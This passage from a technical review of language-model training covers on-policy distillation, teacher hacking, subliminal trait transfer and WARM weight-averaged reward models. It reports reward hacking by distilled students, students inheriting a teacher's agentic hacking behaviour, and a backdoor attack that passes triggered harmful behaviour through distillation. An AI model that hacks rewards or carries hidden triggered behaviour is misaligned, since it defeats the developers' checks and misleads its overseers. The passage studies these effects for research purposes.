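The best divergence also depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL worked much better for instruction tuning, while forward KL worked well for arithmetic. In translation, measures between the two did best. Moving from forward to reverse KL made summaries less varied. It also often improved them when the student sampled freely, but the difference shrank when the student kept to its most probable words. Losing variety could hurt Gemma, because reinforcement learning follows distillation, and best-of-N sampling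 gains little when all N responses are alike.

### Distillation as reinforcement learning

*MiniLLM* applies reverse KL to whole responses. Each token's reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the student to increase the total reward. This is the KL penalty from RLHF, with the teacher as the reference model and no reward model.

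It also led to reward hacking. Some students learned to write repeated phrases or very short or meaningless strings, because the teacher gave these a high probability. To counter this, Gu and colleagues mixed 20% of the teacher's probabilities into the student's when sampling text, and corrected the reward for length. A third change made the training signal less noisy. The full method scored 24.6 on word overlap with reference responses, compared with 20.4 without the mixing and 14.7 without the length correction. Agarwal and colleagues argue that GKD is simpler and more stable because it doesn't try to change which responses the student samples.

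Gu and colleagues also compared kinds of distillation using a 7-billion-parameter student and a 13-billion-parameter teacher from Meta's LLaMA family. GPT-4 rated the responses on three sets of instructions. Each score is the model's total rating as a percentage of the reference answers' total.

| Training | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written responses | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
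| Teacher's probabilities on human-written responses | 73.7 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| MiniLLM | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |
| The teacher itself | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 |

MiniLLM closed between 57% and 71% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the teacher. The other two kinds of distillation never closed more than 37%. However, MiniLLM differs from the other two in both where the training text comes from and the direction of the KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

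*Gemma 2* cites both MiniLLM and GKD, but the team doesn't disclose which divergence it used. GKD works with either direction of KL, so the citations aren't enough to identify the divergence.

### Adoption since 2025

On-policy distillation has since become common. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba used it to train the six smaller Qwen3 models. Those models first learned from responses that larger models had written, with and without written-out reasoning. They then wrote their own responses and learned to match the probabilities of a 32-billion- or 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) cites the report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose title includes on-policy distillation.

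Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen models by distillation instead of the four-stage process, including reinforcement learning, that it used for its largest models. Google distills Gemma first and then applies reinforcement learning. The Qwen results are good evidence that distillation saves compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Alibaba's comparison on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920. The guide attributes the difference to the amount of feedback, since a reward gives one signal per response and a teacher gives one per token. The saving depends on already having a strong teacher, which in this case had itself gone through the four-stage training.

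Alibaba also reports that distillation improved the chance of finding a correct answer within 64 attempts, so its student models had not lost the variety that reinforcement learning needs. The gains from distillation come early. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning from a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised its mathematics score from 11.7% to 24.1% within 50 steps, but needed another 200 steps to reach 30.1%.

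### The warm-up stage

If a student's first attempts look nothing like the teacher's writing, the teacher's probabilities for them may be a poor guide. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started with students that had already been through SFT. Developers still commonly train students in two stages. For example, *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes training a student on 20,000 of the teacher's solutions with forward KL, then on its own responses to 50,000 other prompts with reverse KL.

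In *Simple-OPD*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what the first stage has to teach. They warmed up a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on different kinds of solutions to mathematics problems, and followed each warm-up with 75 steps of on-policy distillation. Solutions with written-out reasoning worked better than bare answers. Reasoning from the teacher worked much better than reasoning from GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 is far stronger. The teacher's wrong solutions worked about as well as its correct ones, and both led to final scores between 35.2 and 36.5.

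Wu and colleagues conclude that the warm-up mainly teaches the student to reason like the teacher. These results support Gemma 2's use of one teacher for both SFT and on-policy distillation. They also make it a little less worrying that Gemma's published data filters don't include a correctness check. But the experiment measured only mathematics, and a false statement about history may do more harm than a calculation error.

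The warm-up matters less when the student can already follow instructions. On-policy distillation alone raised a post-trained student's average score on two mathematics competitions from 12.8 to 38.3, and adding a warm-up raised it to 39.7. But when Wu and colleagues updated all of the base model's weights during the warm-up, its performance outside mathematics fell sharply, and the later distillation did not restore it. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, avoided the problem.

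### Reasoning and factual recall

The most recent evidence, from *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026), complicates the case for distilling at every stage. The paper studies mid-training, a stage after pre-training in which a model continues to predict text from a smaller, carefully chosen collection. The students had 1 billion parameters and the teachers had between 1 and 13 billion.

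When a student started from random weights, moderate distillation with forward KL improved reasoning and factual recall. When the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning, but recall was worse at every setting than with ordinary next-token training. He and colleagues used the same mixture of text in both cases, so the text can't explain the difference.

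Their explanation is that teachers are confident about the next step of a calculation but much less confident about an obscure name or date. Early in training, students learn the facts that teachers are most certain of. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain, and 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. The remaining facts are therefore mostly ones where the teacher spreads its probability over many answers. The original text contains the right answer, but training on the teacher's probabilities dilutes it. For the least certain facts, distillation pushed the student towards the correct token about half as hard as ordinary training did.

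To remedy this, He and colleagues propose Switch Distillation, which uses the teacher only where it is confident and the original text everywhere else. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the average reasoning score by 71% over ordinary training but lowered factual recall by one percentage point. After post-training, the reasoning score was still 32% higher and the gap in recall had closed.

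Google may face the same trade-off. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learned from a teacher over 4 trillion tokens, and the larger ones over 12 and 14 trillion, so for much of that training the models had already learned the easier facts. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.6 to 89.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 9.2 to 10.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Gemma 3's 27B model was the first of that size to have a teacher in pre-training, so the scores fit this trade-off. They are weak evidence for it, because Google also added rewards for correct mathematical answers in Gemma 3, which could account for much of the difference.

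## Can a student pick up or exploit its teacher's errors?

A teacher only approximates the behaviour that developers want. Reward models have the same weakness, and policies learn to exploit it. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) tests whether students exploit their teachers in a similar way. The paper, by a Google DeepMind team that included WARM's first author, Ramé, defines teacher hacking as a student moving closer to its teacher while moving further from the behaviour that the teacher approximates.

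Suppose the ideal model would write "big" half the time and "large" half the time, and the teacher writes "big" 70% of the time. A student starts at 30% and moves towards the teacher, matching the ideal when it reaches 50%. As it continues to 70%, its forward KL from the teacher falls from 0.08 to zero, while its forward KL from the ideal rises from zero to 0.09.

### Teacher hacking in a controlled experiment

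Nobody can measure a model's distance from ideal human behaviour. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore let another model, the oracle, define the ideal, much as Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were T5 models with 77 million, 250 million or 800 million. The main experiment, on summarising news, paired an 800-million-parameter teacher with a 250-million-parameter student:

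1. The oracle wrote responses to 25,000 prompts, and both teacher and student learned from them by SFT.
2. The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities, using 200,000 prompts and no further data from the oracle.
3. On held-out prompts, the team measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle.

The team trained the student for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on a fixed dataset of one teacher response per prompt. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also get worse at imitating the teacher on held-out prompts. Training for only one to three epochs did not cause the rise.

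Hacking disappeared when the teacher or the student generated fresh responses throughout training. Having the student generate only some of the batches also helped. At 10%, the distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the team saw no hacking. The pattern was the same with forward and reverse KL.

In the "big" and "large" example, the student would overshoot with any source of text, but in the experiment it overshot only with repeated text. The overshoot in the experiment therefore probably came more from learning accidental features of a fixed set of responses than from faithfully imitating a flawed teacher. Even with fresh text, a student that matched its teacher perfectly would have all of the teacher's errors.

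The variety of prompts mattered too. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of responses constant but used either half of the prompts with two responses each or a fifth with five each. The student stayed about as far from the teacher but ended up further from the oracle. The same happened in instruction following but not in translation, perhaps because the translation dataset contained mostly short, similar sentences. Keeping all the prompts and generating two or three responses to each reduced hacking.

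Developers have no oracle, so they need a warning sign they can measure. With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher followed a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With fixed data, it departed from that line at about the time hacking began. But this sign may miss some cases, since cutting the number of prompts made hacking worse while barely changing the distance.

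The results varied with model size. When the 250-million-parameter model taught the 77-million-parameter one, the student's distance from the teacher stalled instead of falling, which only loosely fits the definition of hacking. With the 800-million-parameter teacher, the smallest student simply overfitted. All these models are tiny by current standards.

Gemma 2's training had two of the protections. The student wrote some of the training text, and the prompts came partly from a collection of a million conversations. The Gemma Team hasn't disclosed how many times it reused the teacher's responses, but teacher hacking of this kind is probably a minor risk for Gemma.

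### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the responses made up entirely of numbers, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them, and asked it for its favourite animal.

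In one Qwen test, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of transfer depends mainly on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Masking those tokens during training mostly removes the effect.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. Giving a model a trait changes its weights, which slightly changes everything it writes, including its numbers. If the student starts from the same weights, an update that makes its numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, so the student acquires the trait too. In a model with different starting weights, the same update could have quite different side effects.

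The effect is fragile in some settings. In the wolf test, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. Transfer also depended on the LoRA rank, which sets how many weights the method adds. It was weak at very low and very high ranks and vanished when the team trained all the model's weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small research model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same starting weights. The table shows how often a student trained on number lists was more likely than every control student to name the target animal, and the median gain in those cases.

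| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another model family | 14 | 2.5 |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but with number lists they make transfer much stronger. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also needed long training that damaged the student's general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Tests with dogs and tigers,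 and with the two models' roles reversed, showed no clear transfer either.

Having different weights from its teacher protects a student less under on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears, had the students continue ordinary text, and screened out any mention of the animal. The preference still passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and transfer was not consistently stronger in pairs built from the same model. This is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, so a student can learn that "bear" has become more likely even if the word never appears in the text. Removing animal names from the training loss greatly reduced the transfer.

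Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as harmless preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students that learned only from the number lists of a teacher that hacks in an agentic task attempted to hack in 58.3% of episodes. Attackers might also exploit on-policy distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a teacher with a deliberately planted trigger passed harmful behaviour to a clean student through prompts that contained the trigger. The attack does not show that such behaviour arises by accident when the teacher and the prompts are clean.

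Google has not disclosed Gemma's teacher, so we don't know how closely the two models' weights match. They almost certainly didn't start from identical weights, because a larger teacher can't share its full set of weights with a smaller student, though developers can build one model from parts of another. That is only partly reassuring, because Gemma's training includes on-policy distillation, where matching weights seem to matter least.

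The teacher and student do need compatible tokenizers, the systems that divide text into tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, so a Gemini teacher would meet this requirement. However, Pythia-160M picked up little from any of the larger Pythia teachers, and Google also pairs a large teacher with a small student. The teacher must also have an unwanted trait to pass on, and outsiders can't check that either.

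### Repetition that the teacher accepts

On-policy distillation has its own failures, because the student generates the text that the teacher responds to. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems. During training, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one student repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

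The teacher did not correct the student's loops. When a sentence has already appeared many times, the best prediction is that it will appear again, so the teacher also gave the repetition a high probability. After sixteen repetitions, the KL divergence between the two models had fallen by a factor of 63, so the training loss was low where the response was worst. When Yu and colleagues let the teacher continue from the student's loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

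The student's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks was 6.9% both before and after distillation, while the teacher's was 36.6%. The student's responses averaged 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of them had no final answer in the required format. The same method raised accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7% when the teacher and student were closely matched models with 1.5 billion parameters.

This appears to contradict Tiapkin and colleagues, who found that text written by the student prevented hacking, but the experiments differed. Their students had learned from the oracle first and wrote short summaries and translations, which leave little room for loops, while Yu and colleagues started from a base model and trained it on long solutions. Yu and colleagues also compared probabilities only for the token the student had chosen, so the student learned little about good tokens it never tried. Adding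 the teacher's top choices to the training loss and limiting the largest corrections raised accuracy to 20.3% and cut the average length to 7,294 tokens.

Distillation can also harm a student when the teacher adds no errors of its own. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match a frozen copy of itself. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2% when the teacher's prompt contained only the problem, but rose to 31.5% when the prompt also included a worked solution to a different problem. The effect of distillation can evidently depend as much on the teacher's prompt as on the teacher model itself.

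### Students that solve a problem and do not stop

A model that reasons at length has to both solve the problem and recognise when it has solved it. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) separates these abilities. It distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. In thinking mode, the students first learned the format from 5,878 short solutions, then trained on their own responses of up to 7,168 tokens.

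The table shows how often training responses ended their reasoning, before and after a sudden drop at step 6. It also gives accuracy on three math benchmarks, counting a response as correct if any answer it marks is correct.

| Student | Ended reasoning, steps 1–5 (%) | Ended reasoning, steps 6–10 (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 61.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 | 65.1 |
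| 1.7B | 44.5 | 12.8 | 35.8 | 39.2 |
| 0.6B | 58.3 | 11.3 | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Without a thinking mode, the students kept stopping normally, and the two smaller ones gained far more, 14.6 and 28.0 points.

The teacher's probabilities explain much of the difference. Where the 4B student ended its reasoning, the teacher typically gave that choice a probability of 98%. In a typical response that ran to the limit, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million. Training therefore reinforced some of the stops that students already made but taught them no new ones. Most of the stops that survived came with correct answers, but only 4% of the 0.6B student's early stops did.

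After distillation, 21% to 30% of the unfinished responses contained the correct answer, four to seven times the rate expected by chance. The answer typically appeared in the first fifth of the text, and the student then wrote tens of thousands more characters.

Warming up on the teacher's own solutions did not help students end their responses, although Wu and colleagues had found such solutions best for accuracy. After this warm-up, the two smaller students never finished a response in the final tests and marked an average of more than 150 answers per response. Some responses gave the correct answer and later replaced it with a wrong one.

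Distillation also added little to the range of problems that students could solve. In all 27 combinations of training route, size and benchmark, the distilled student solved a smaller share of problems in one attempt than it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. The share solved at least once in that many attempts usually changed by 10 points or less with distillation, and it fell slightly for the two smaller students in the table.

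### Reinforcement learning after distillation

No published experiment tests how these failures carry over into Gemma's reinforcement learning, but that training would probably correct some of them. An answer check gives no reward to a looping response that never reaches an answer, even if the teacher assigns the loop a high probability. When Yu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with such a check directly to the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, it reached 16.3% accuracy, and only 17.1% of its responses lacked a final answer in the required format.

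Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the policy sometimes produces. Late in distillation, the 0.6B thinking student ended its reasoning in 2.3% of training responses. If those responses were spread evenly across problems, a similar policy making 16 attempts at each problem would produce no finished response for about two problems in three. Reinforcement learning from such a student would be slow and expensive.

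The KL penalty could also preserve errors the student learned from its teacher. If the distilled student serves as the anchor, training favors correcting a mistake only when the extra reward outweighs the penalty for departing from the student's habits. Google has not disclosed Gemma's anchor or the strength of its penalty, so outsiders can't say how large this effect is.

Traits that the reward doesn't measure would be harder to remove through reinforcement learning after distillation. A false belief or an odd preference may never affect the score, and a reward model that shares the teacher's mistake would reinforce it. This makes the reliability of the reward model more important.

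## Why average the weights of several reward models?

A policy can exploit any mistake its reward model makes, and some of those mistakes arise by chance in a single training run. For example, two reward models trained on the same comparisons in different orders will score some responses differently. If these chance mistakes differ from run to run, combining the models from several runs should cancel many of them and leave the policy less to exploit.

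Earlier researchers combined reward models in prediction ensembles, which reduced reward hacking but required running every model for each score. Ramé and colleagues designed WARM to give the same protection with only one model to run. They also wanted it to cope better with policy drift and inconsistent labels, the two problems they blamed for reward hacking.

### How WARM builds a reward model

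The procedure has three steps:

1. Take a pre-trained language model that has been through SFT and give it a new last layer for scoring. Train only this layer at first, with the rest of the model frozen.
2. Make M copies and fine-tune each on the same preference data with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Vary the order of the data, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random).
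3. Average the weights of the M copies, counting each copy equally.

Training the new layer on its own is called linear probing. A scoring layer that starts from random weights causes large, arbitrary changes in the layers below it, which can make the copies' weights diverge. In Ramé and colleagues' tests, weight averaging consistently matched or beat a prediction ensemble, except when they skipped linear probing.

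The copies have to differ, because averaging identical models achieves nothing. But *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that averaging breaks down when fine-tuning moves models far from their shared start. Ramé and colleagues therefore varied the settings only slightly, using learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001 and dropout rates of 5% or 10%. They trained every copy for 10,000 steps.

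Another source of variety, called Baklava, starts the copies from different checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during SFT, rather than starting them all from the finished SFT model. The experiments used checkpoints from steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 of one SFT run. The name refers to the diamond shape of the diagram, in which the runs branch off from one line of training and meet again in the average. All the copies still share their pre-training and their initial scoring layer, and the extra variety requires no extra computation because the SFT run produces these checkpoints anyway. Checkpoints from much earlier in SFT would make the reward models far less accurate.

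Training one reward model and averaging checkpoints from that run would take even less compute. Ramé and colleagues tried this with checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 10,000, but it performed worse than averaging models from separate runs. Late checkpoints from one run are too similar for averaging to help much, and early ones are less accurate, which makes the averaged model worse. WARM therefore uses only the last checkpoint of each run.

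### Linear mode connectivity in reward models

The method works only if the averaged weights still make a good reward model. Ramé and colleagues measured this by pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model scores the preferred response at least as high as the rejected one. For two reward models with weights φ₁ and φ₂, they state the condition as

Acc((1 − λ)·φ₁ + λ·φ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂)

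for every λ between 0 and 1. The left side is the accuracy of a merged model, and the right side is the same mixture of the two separate accuracies. If the models score 75.8% and 76.2%, their equal average must reach at least 76.0%. The inequality is an observation about models that share their pre-training, and nothing guarantees it for a new pair.

Ramé and colleagues tested the inequality on summaries from models that had supplied none of the training data. They merged pairs of reward models that differed in the order of the data, the learning rate or the SFT checkpoint, and it held each time. But the gains were small, with all accuracies before and after merging between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

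The inequality also held on the second type of data Ramé and colleagues used, Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. On this data, they also merged a reward model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness, and the merged model could judge both.

### Weight averaging compared with a prediction ensemble

WARM and ensembling both require M fine-tuning runs, so they need the same compute to train. WARM uses less compute during reinforcement learning because it runs one model on each response instead of M. With WARM, a developer with a fixed compute budget doesn't have to choose between one large reward model and an ensemble of small ones.

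On unfamiliar text, the two methods should perform about equally well. The reason is that each fine-tuned model is only a small step from the average. Write the weights of model i as φ̄ + δᵢ, where φ̄ is the average and δᵢ is the model's deviation from it. For small deviations, the score changes almost in proportion to the weights:

r(φ̄ + δᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r · δᵢ

where ∇r describes how the score responds to each weight. The deviations add up to zero, so averaging these scores over all M models leaves r(φ̄), the score of the merged model. In the tests on new summaries, the accuracy of the two methods was indeed nearly the same.

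The resemblance lets researchers apply the theory of ensembles to weight averaging. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) divides the expected error of an averaged model into four parts:

error ≈ bias² + variance/M + covariance·(M − 1)/M + locality

Bias is the error that remains on average over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much a single model's predictions change from run to run, and covariance measures how much different models' predictions deviate together. Locality is the penalty when the models' weights are too far apart to average well.

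Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6. Ignoring bias and locality, a single model has an error of 1, an average of six has 0.67 and an average of ten has 0.64. Adding more models can't bring the error below 0.6, so variety among the models matters more than how many there are. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias at all.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge two advantages of prediction ensembles. Ensembles can combine models with different architectures or pre-training, which weight averaging can't. They also show how much their members disagree about a response, so a developer can lower the reward when the disagreement is large. A merged model gives only one score, which can't show disagreement. Ramé and colleagues add that, in earlier research, plain averages often did about as well as more complex methods that used the disagreement.

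### Training on wrong labels

The two methods differ more clearly when some training labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 25% of the training comparisons, trained pairs of reward models on the altered data, and combined each pair using both methods. The table shows their main example. Each range covers the separate models and their combinations. On the swapped comparisons, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so a lower figure is better.

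| Comparisons | Accuracy (%) | Averaged weights relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training, swapped labels | 45–49 | Much lower |
| Training, correct labels | 89.4–90.2 | Slightly lower |
| Held out, same kind of summaries | 76.6–77.8 | Equal or slightly higher |
| Held out, summaries from new models | 70.8–71.6 | Higher |

The averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble. It also did slightly worse on the correct training labels, which suggests that it memorised less overall, but it did better on new summaries. Other pairs of reward models showed the same pattern.

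But the averaged model still memorised many wrong labels. The reward models ranked about 77% of ordinary held-out comparisons correctly. A model that had learned nothing from the swapped labels should do about as well on those comparisons, so it would agree with the wrong label only about 23% of the time. The averaged model agreed with it about 45% of the time. By a rough calculation, averaging cut the share of wrong labels that were memorised from about a third to somewhat more than a quarter.

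The benefit on new summaries was also modest. In the main example, all the results were within one percentage point of each other, although Ramé and colleagues call weight averaging "far better" than the ensemble on these summaries. Wrong labels had lowered accuracy on them by about five points compared with the clean experiment, and averaging two models recovered less than one point.

Swapping labels at random also makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Real labellers make some random errors, but they also share habits, such as favouring longer answers. Random errors have no pattern, so a model has to memorise each one, and different runs may memorise different ones, whereas every run can learn the pattern in a shared habit.

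### Features that only some runs learn

A small example shows why weight averaging could suppress accidental features more strongly than an ensemble does. Suppose a reward model has two layers. The first detects features of a response, and the second sets how much each feature adds to the score. If the model learns to use a feature during a training run, that feature has strength 1 in both layers. Otherwise, it has strength 0 in both. The feature's effect on the score is the product of the two strengths.

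If only one of four runs has learned a certain feature, with a strength of 1 in each of two layers, the feature's effect in that run is 1 × 1 = 1. A prediction ensemble averages this with 0 from each of the other three runs, so the average effect is 1/4. Weight averaging reduces the feature's strength to 1/4 in each layer, so its effect is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. A feature that all four runs have learned keeps a strength of 1 in both layers, so its effect is 1 with either method.

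| Runs that learned the feature | Effect in an ensemble | Effect after averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

This can determine whether a policy benefits from exploiting a flaw. Suppose every run gives a summary 1 point for being accurate, and one run has a quirk that adds 6 points for ending with an exclamation mark. A policy trained on that run alone would quickly learn to use exclamation marks. In an ensemble, the quirk is still worth 1.5 points, more than accuracy. After weight averaging, it is worth 0.375 points, so a policy that had to choose between the two would score higher by being accurate.

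Ramé and colleagues consider a very large number of runs, each of which learns a given feature with probability p. The feature's effect approaches p in an ensemble and p² after weight averaging. They compare weight averaging to a logical AND, because a feature has to be present in both layers to count. In their view, features that let a model memorise a wrong label tend to be specific to one run, while features that generalise appear in most runs.

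They built on a model from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, which compares two networks. Combining the weights gives a shared feature a coefficient of 4 and an unshared feature a coefficient of 1, while combining the outputs gives them 2 and 1. Rescaling divides the coefficients by 4 for weights and by 2 for outputs. The shared feature then has a final effect of 1 with both methods, but the unshared feature has an effect of 1/4 with combined weights and 1/2 with combined outputs. The values for the unshared feature match those in the example of four runs when two have learned a feature.

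The theory makes the strong simplifying assumptions that features don't overlap, that a run either uses a feature fully or ignores it, and that training data are unlimited. Ramé and colleagues also extend the result to a network with L layers, where the effect becomes p to the power L. That can't be literally true of a large language model. In a network with 30 layers, a feature that 90% of runs had learned would keep only 4% of its effect, and averaging would destroy much of what the models had learned. Weight averaging mostly behaves like an ensemble, and the squared effect may plausibly explain the small difference between them.

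The arithmetic is also the same for good and bad features. If one run in four learns to recognise a subtle factual error, weight averaging shrinks that ability to 1/16 too. The method works to the extent that sound features are more common across runs than unsound ones.

This account is consistent with the merged model's ability to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, even though each of its parents had trained on only one of them. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so if averaging shrinks both abilities by the same amount, the merged model can still rank responses correctly on either criterion.

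### Errors that every run shares

Averaging does not reduce the effect of a flaw that all the runs have learned. If all four runs in the example gave 6 points for an exclamation mark, their average would too, and the policy could exploit the flaw as easily as before. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that if every reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM will too.

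Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, provide the most direct evidence. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older Google language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In part of the training data, they planted shortcuts, such as a special token that gave away the answer. They then averaged the weights of six models that had each learned a different shortcut. The merged model almost completely lost all six shortcuts and judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate models did.

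They then trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. The averaged model lost the two separate shortcuts but kept the shared one, with only a small drop in accuracy.

A test of memorisation gave the same result. Zaman and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were common to all three. They measured memorisation on a scale where the original GPT-2 scores 1.00 and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each copy scored 0.22 on the articles it had seen. The model made by averaging the three copies' weights scored about 0.66 on articles that only one copy had seen and 0.24 on the shared ones. Averaging therefore undid more than half of the memorisation of unshared articles, but almost none of the memorisation of shared ones.

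Zaman and colleagues trained their models on different data, whereas all the runs in WARM use the same comparisons, including the same mistakes, so shared errors should be more common in WARM. Its runs differ only in data order, training settings and SFT checkpoint, and none of these would prevent a run from learning a bias that appears throughout the labels.

The same limit applies to prediction ensembles. Lin and colleagues give an example with three kinds of animal. One model recognises dogs, cows and camels by their shape and background, and another by their shape and fur. Shown a dog with brown, camel-like fur standing on grass, the first says cow and the second says camel:

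| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right. If both had relied on the background, the average would also have answered "cow".

Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images of handwritten digits. They added 32 coloured patches to each image. The colours predicted the digit in training but often misled the models in testing. Two networks relied on different patches and reached 71.1% and 71.8% accuracy in one test, while an ensemble of the two reached 78.6%. When the images had only one misleading colour, both networks learned it and the ensemble gained little.

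Pre-training is another source of shared errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Meta's Llama models systematically favour different values from those built on Gemma, and traces the differences to the underlying language models. The differences also appeared in reward models that the researchers trained themselves, with the source and amount of preference data held constant. WARM can't average out such a bias, because its runs must all start from one pre-trained model. A prediction ensemble could include both Llama and Gemma, but it would still keep any bias they share.

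Training each reward model on data from a different group of labellers could reduce the errors the models share. Ramé and colleagues suggest merging models trained this way, but they didn't test it. Averaging would then be more likely to weaken labelling habits found in only one group, but it might also weaken a minority's legitimate preferences.

### The summarisation experiments

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summarising posts from the website Reddit. The task uses a standard dataset of 123,000 posts, with summaries written by versions of GPT-3. Several models from Google's PaLM family had separate roles:

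| Role | Model | Size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the training comparisons and judges the final summaries | PaLM-L | 340 billion |
| Policy | PaLM-XS | 8 billion |
| Reward models | PaLM-XXS | 1 billion |

PaLM-L, rather than people, did all the labelling and judging in these experiments. It compared pairs of summaries after reasoning step by step, and was given each pair in both orders so that position would not affect the result. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier research in which judgements made this way matched people's about as often as people agreed with one another.

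A control reward model was used to detect reward hacking during training. It scored the policy's summaries but played no part in training the policy. It was a PaLM-XS model, larger than the reward models under test and pre-trained separately from them. It correctly ranked 80.1% of the comparisons between new summaries, compared with about 76% for the smaller reward models.

The team trained ten reward models and ranked them by their accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between new summaries. WARM with M = 2 averages the weights of the best two models, and WARM with M = 6 averages those of the best six. The baselines were each of the best two models alone and an ensemble of both. Adding models from best to worst gave higher accuracy than adding them in random order. However, this selection needs labelled comparisons of text like the policy's later output, including text from policies already trained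 by RLHF. A developer may not have these comparisons at the start of a project.

#### Best-of-N sampling

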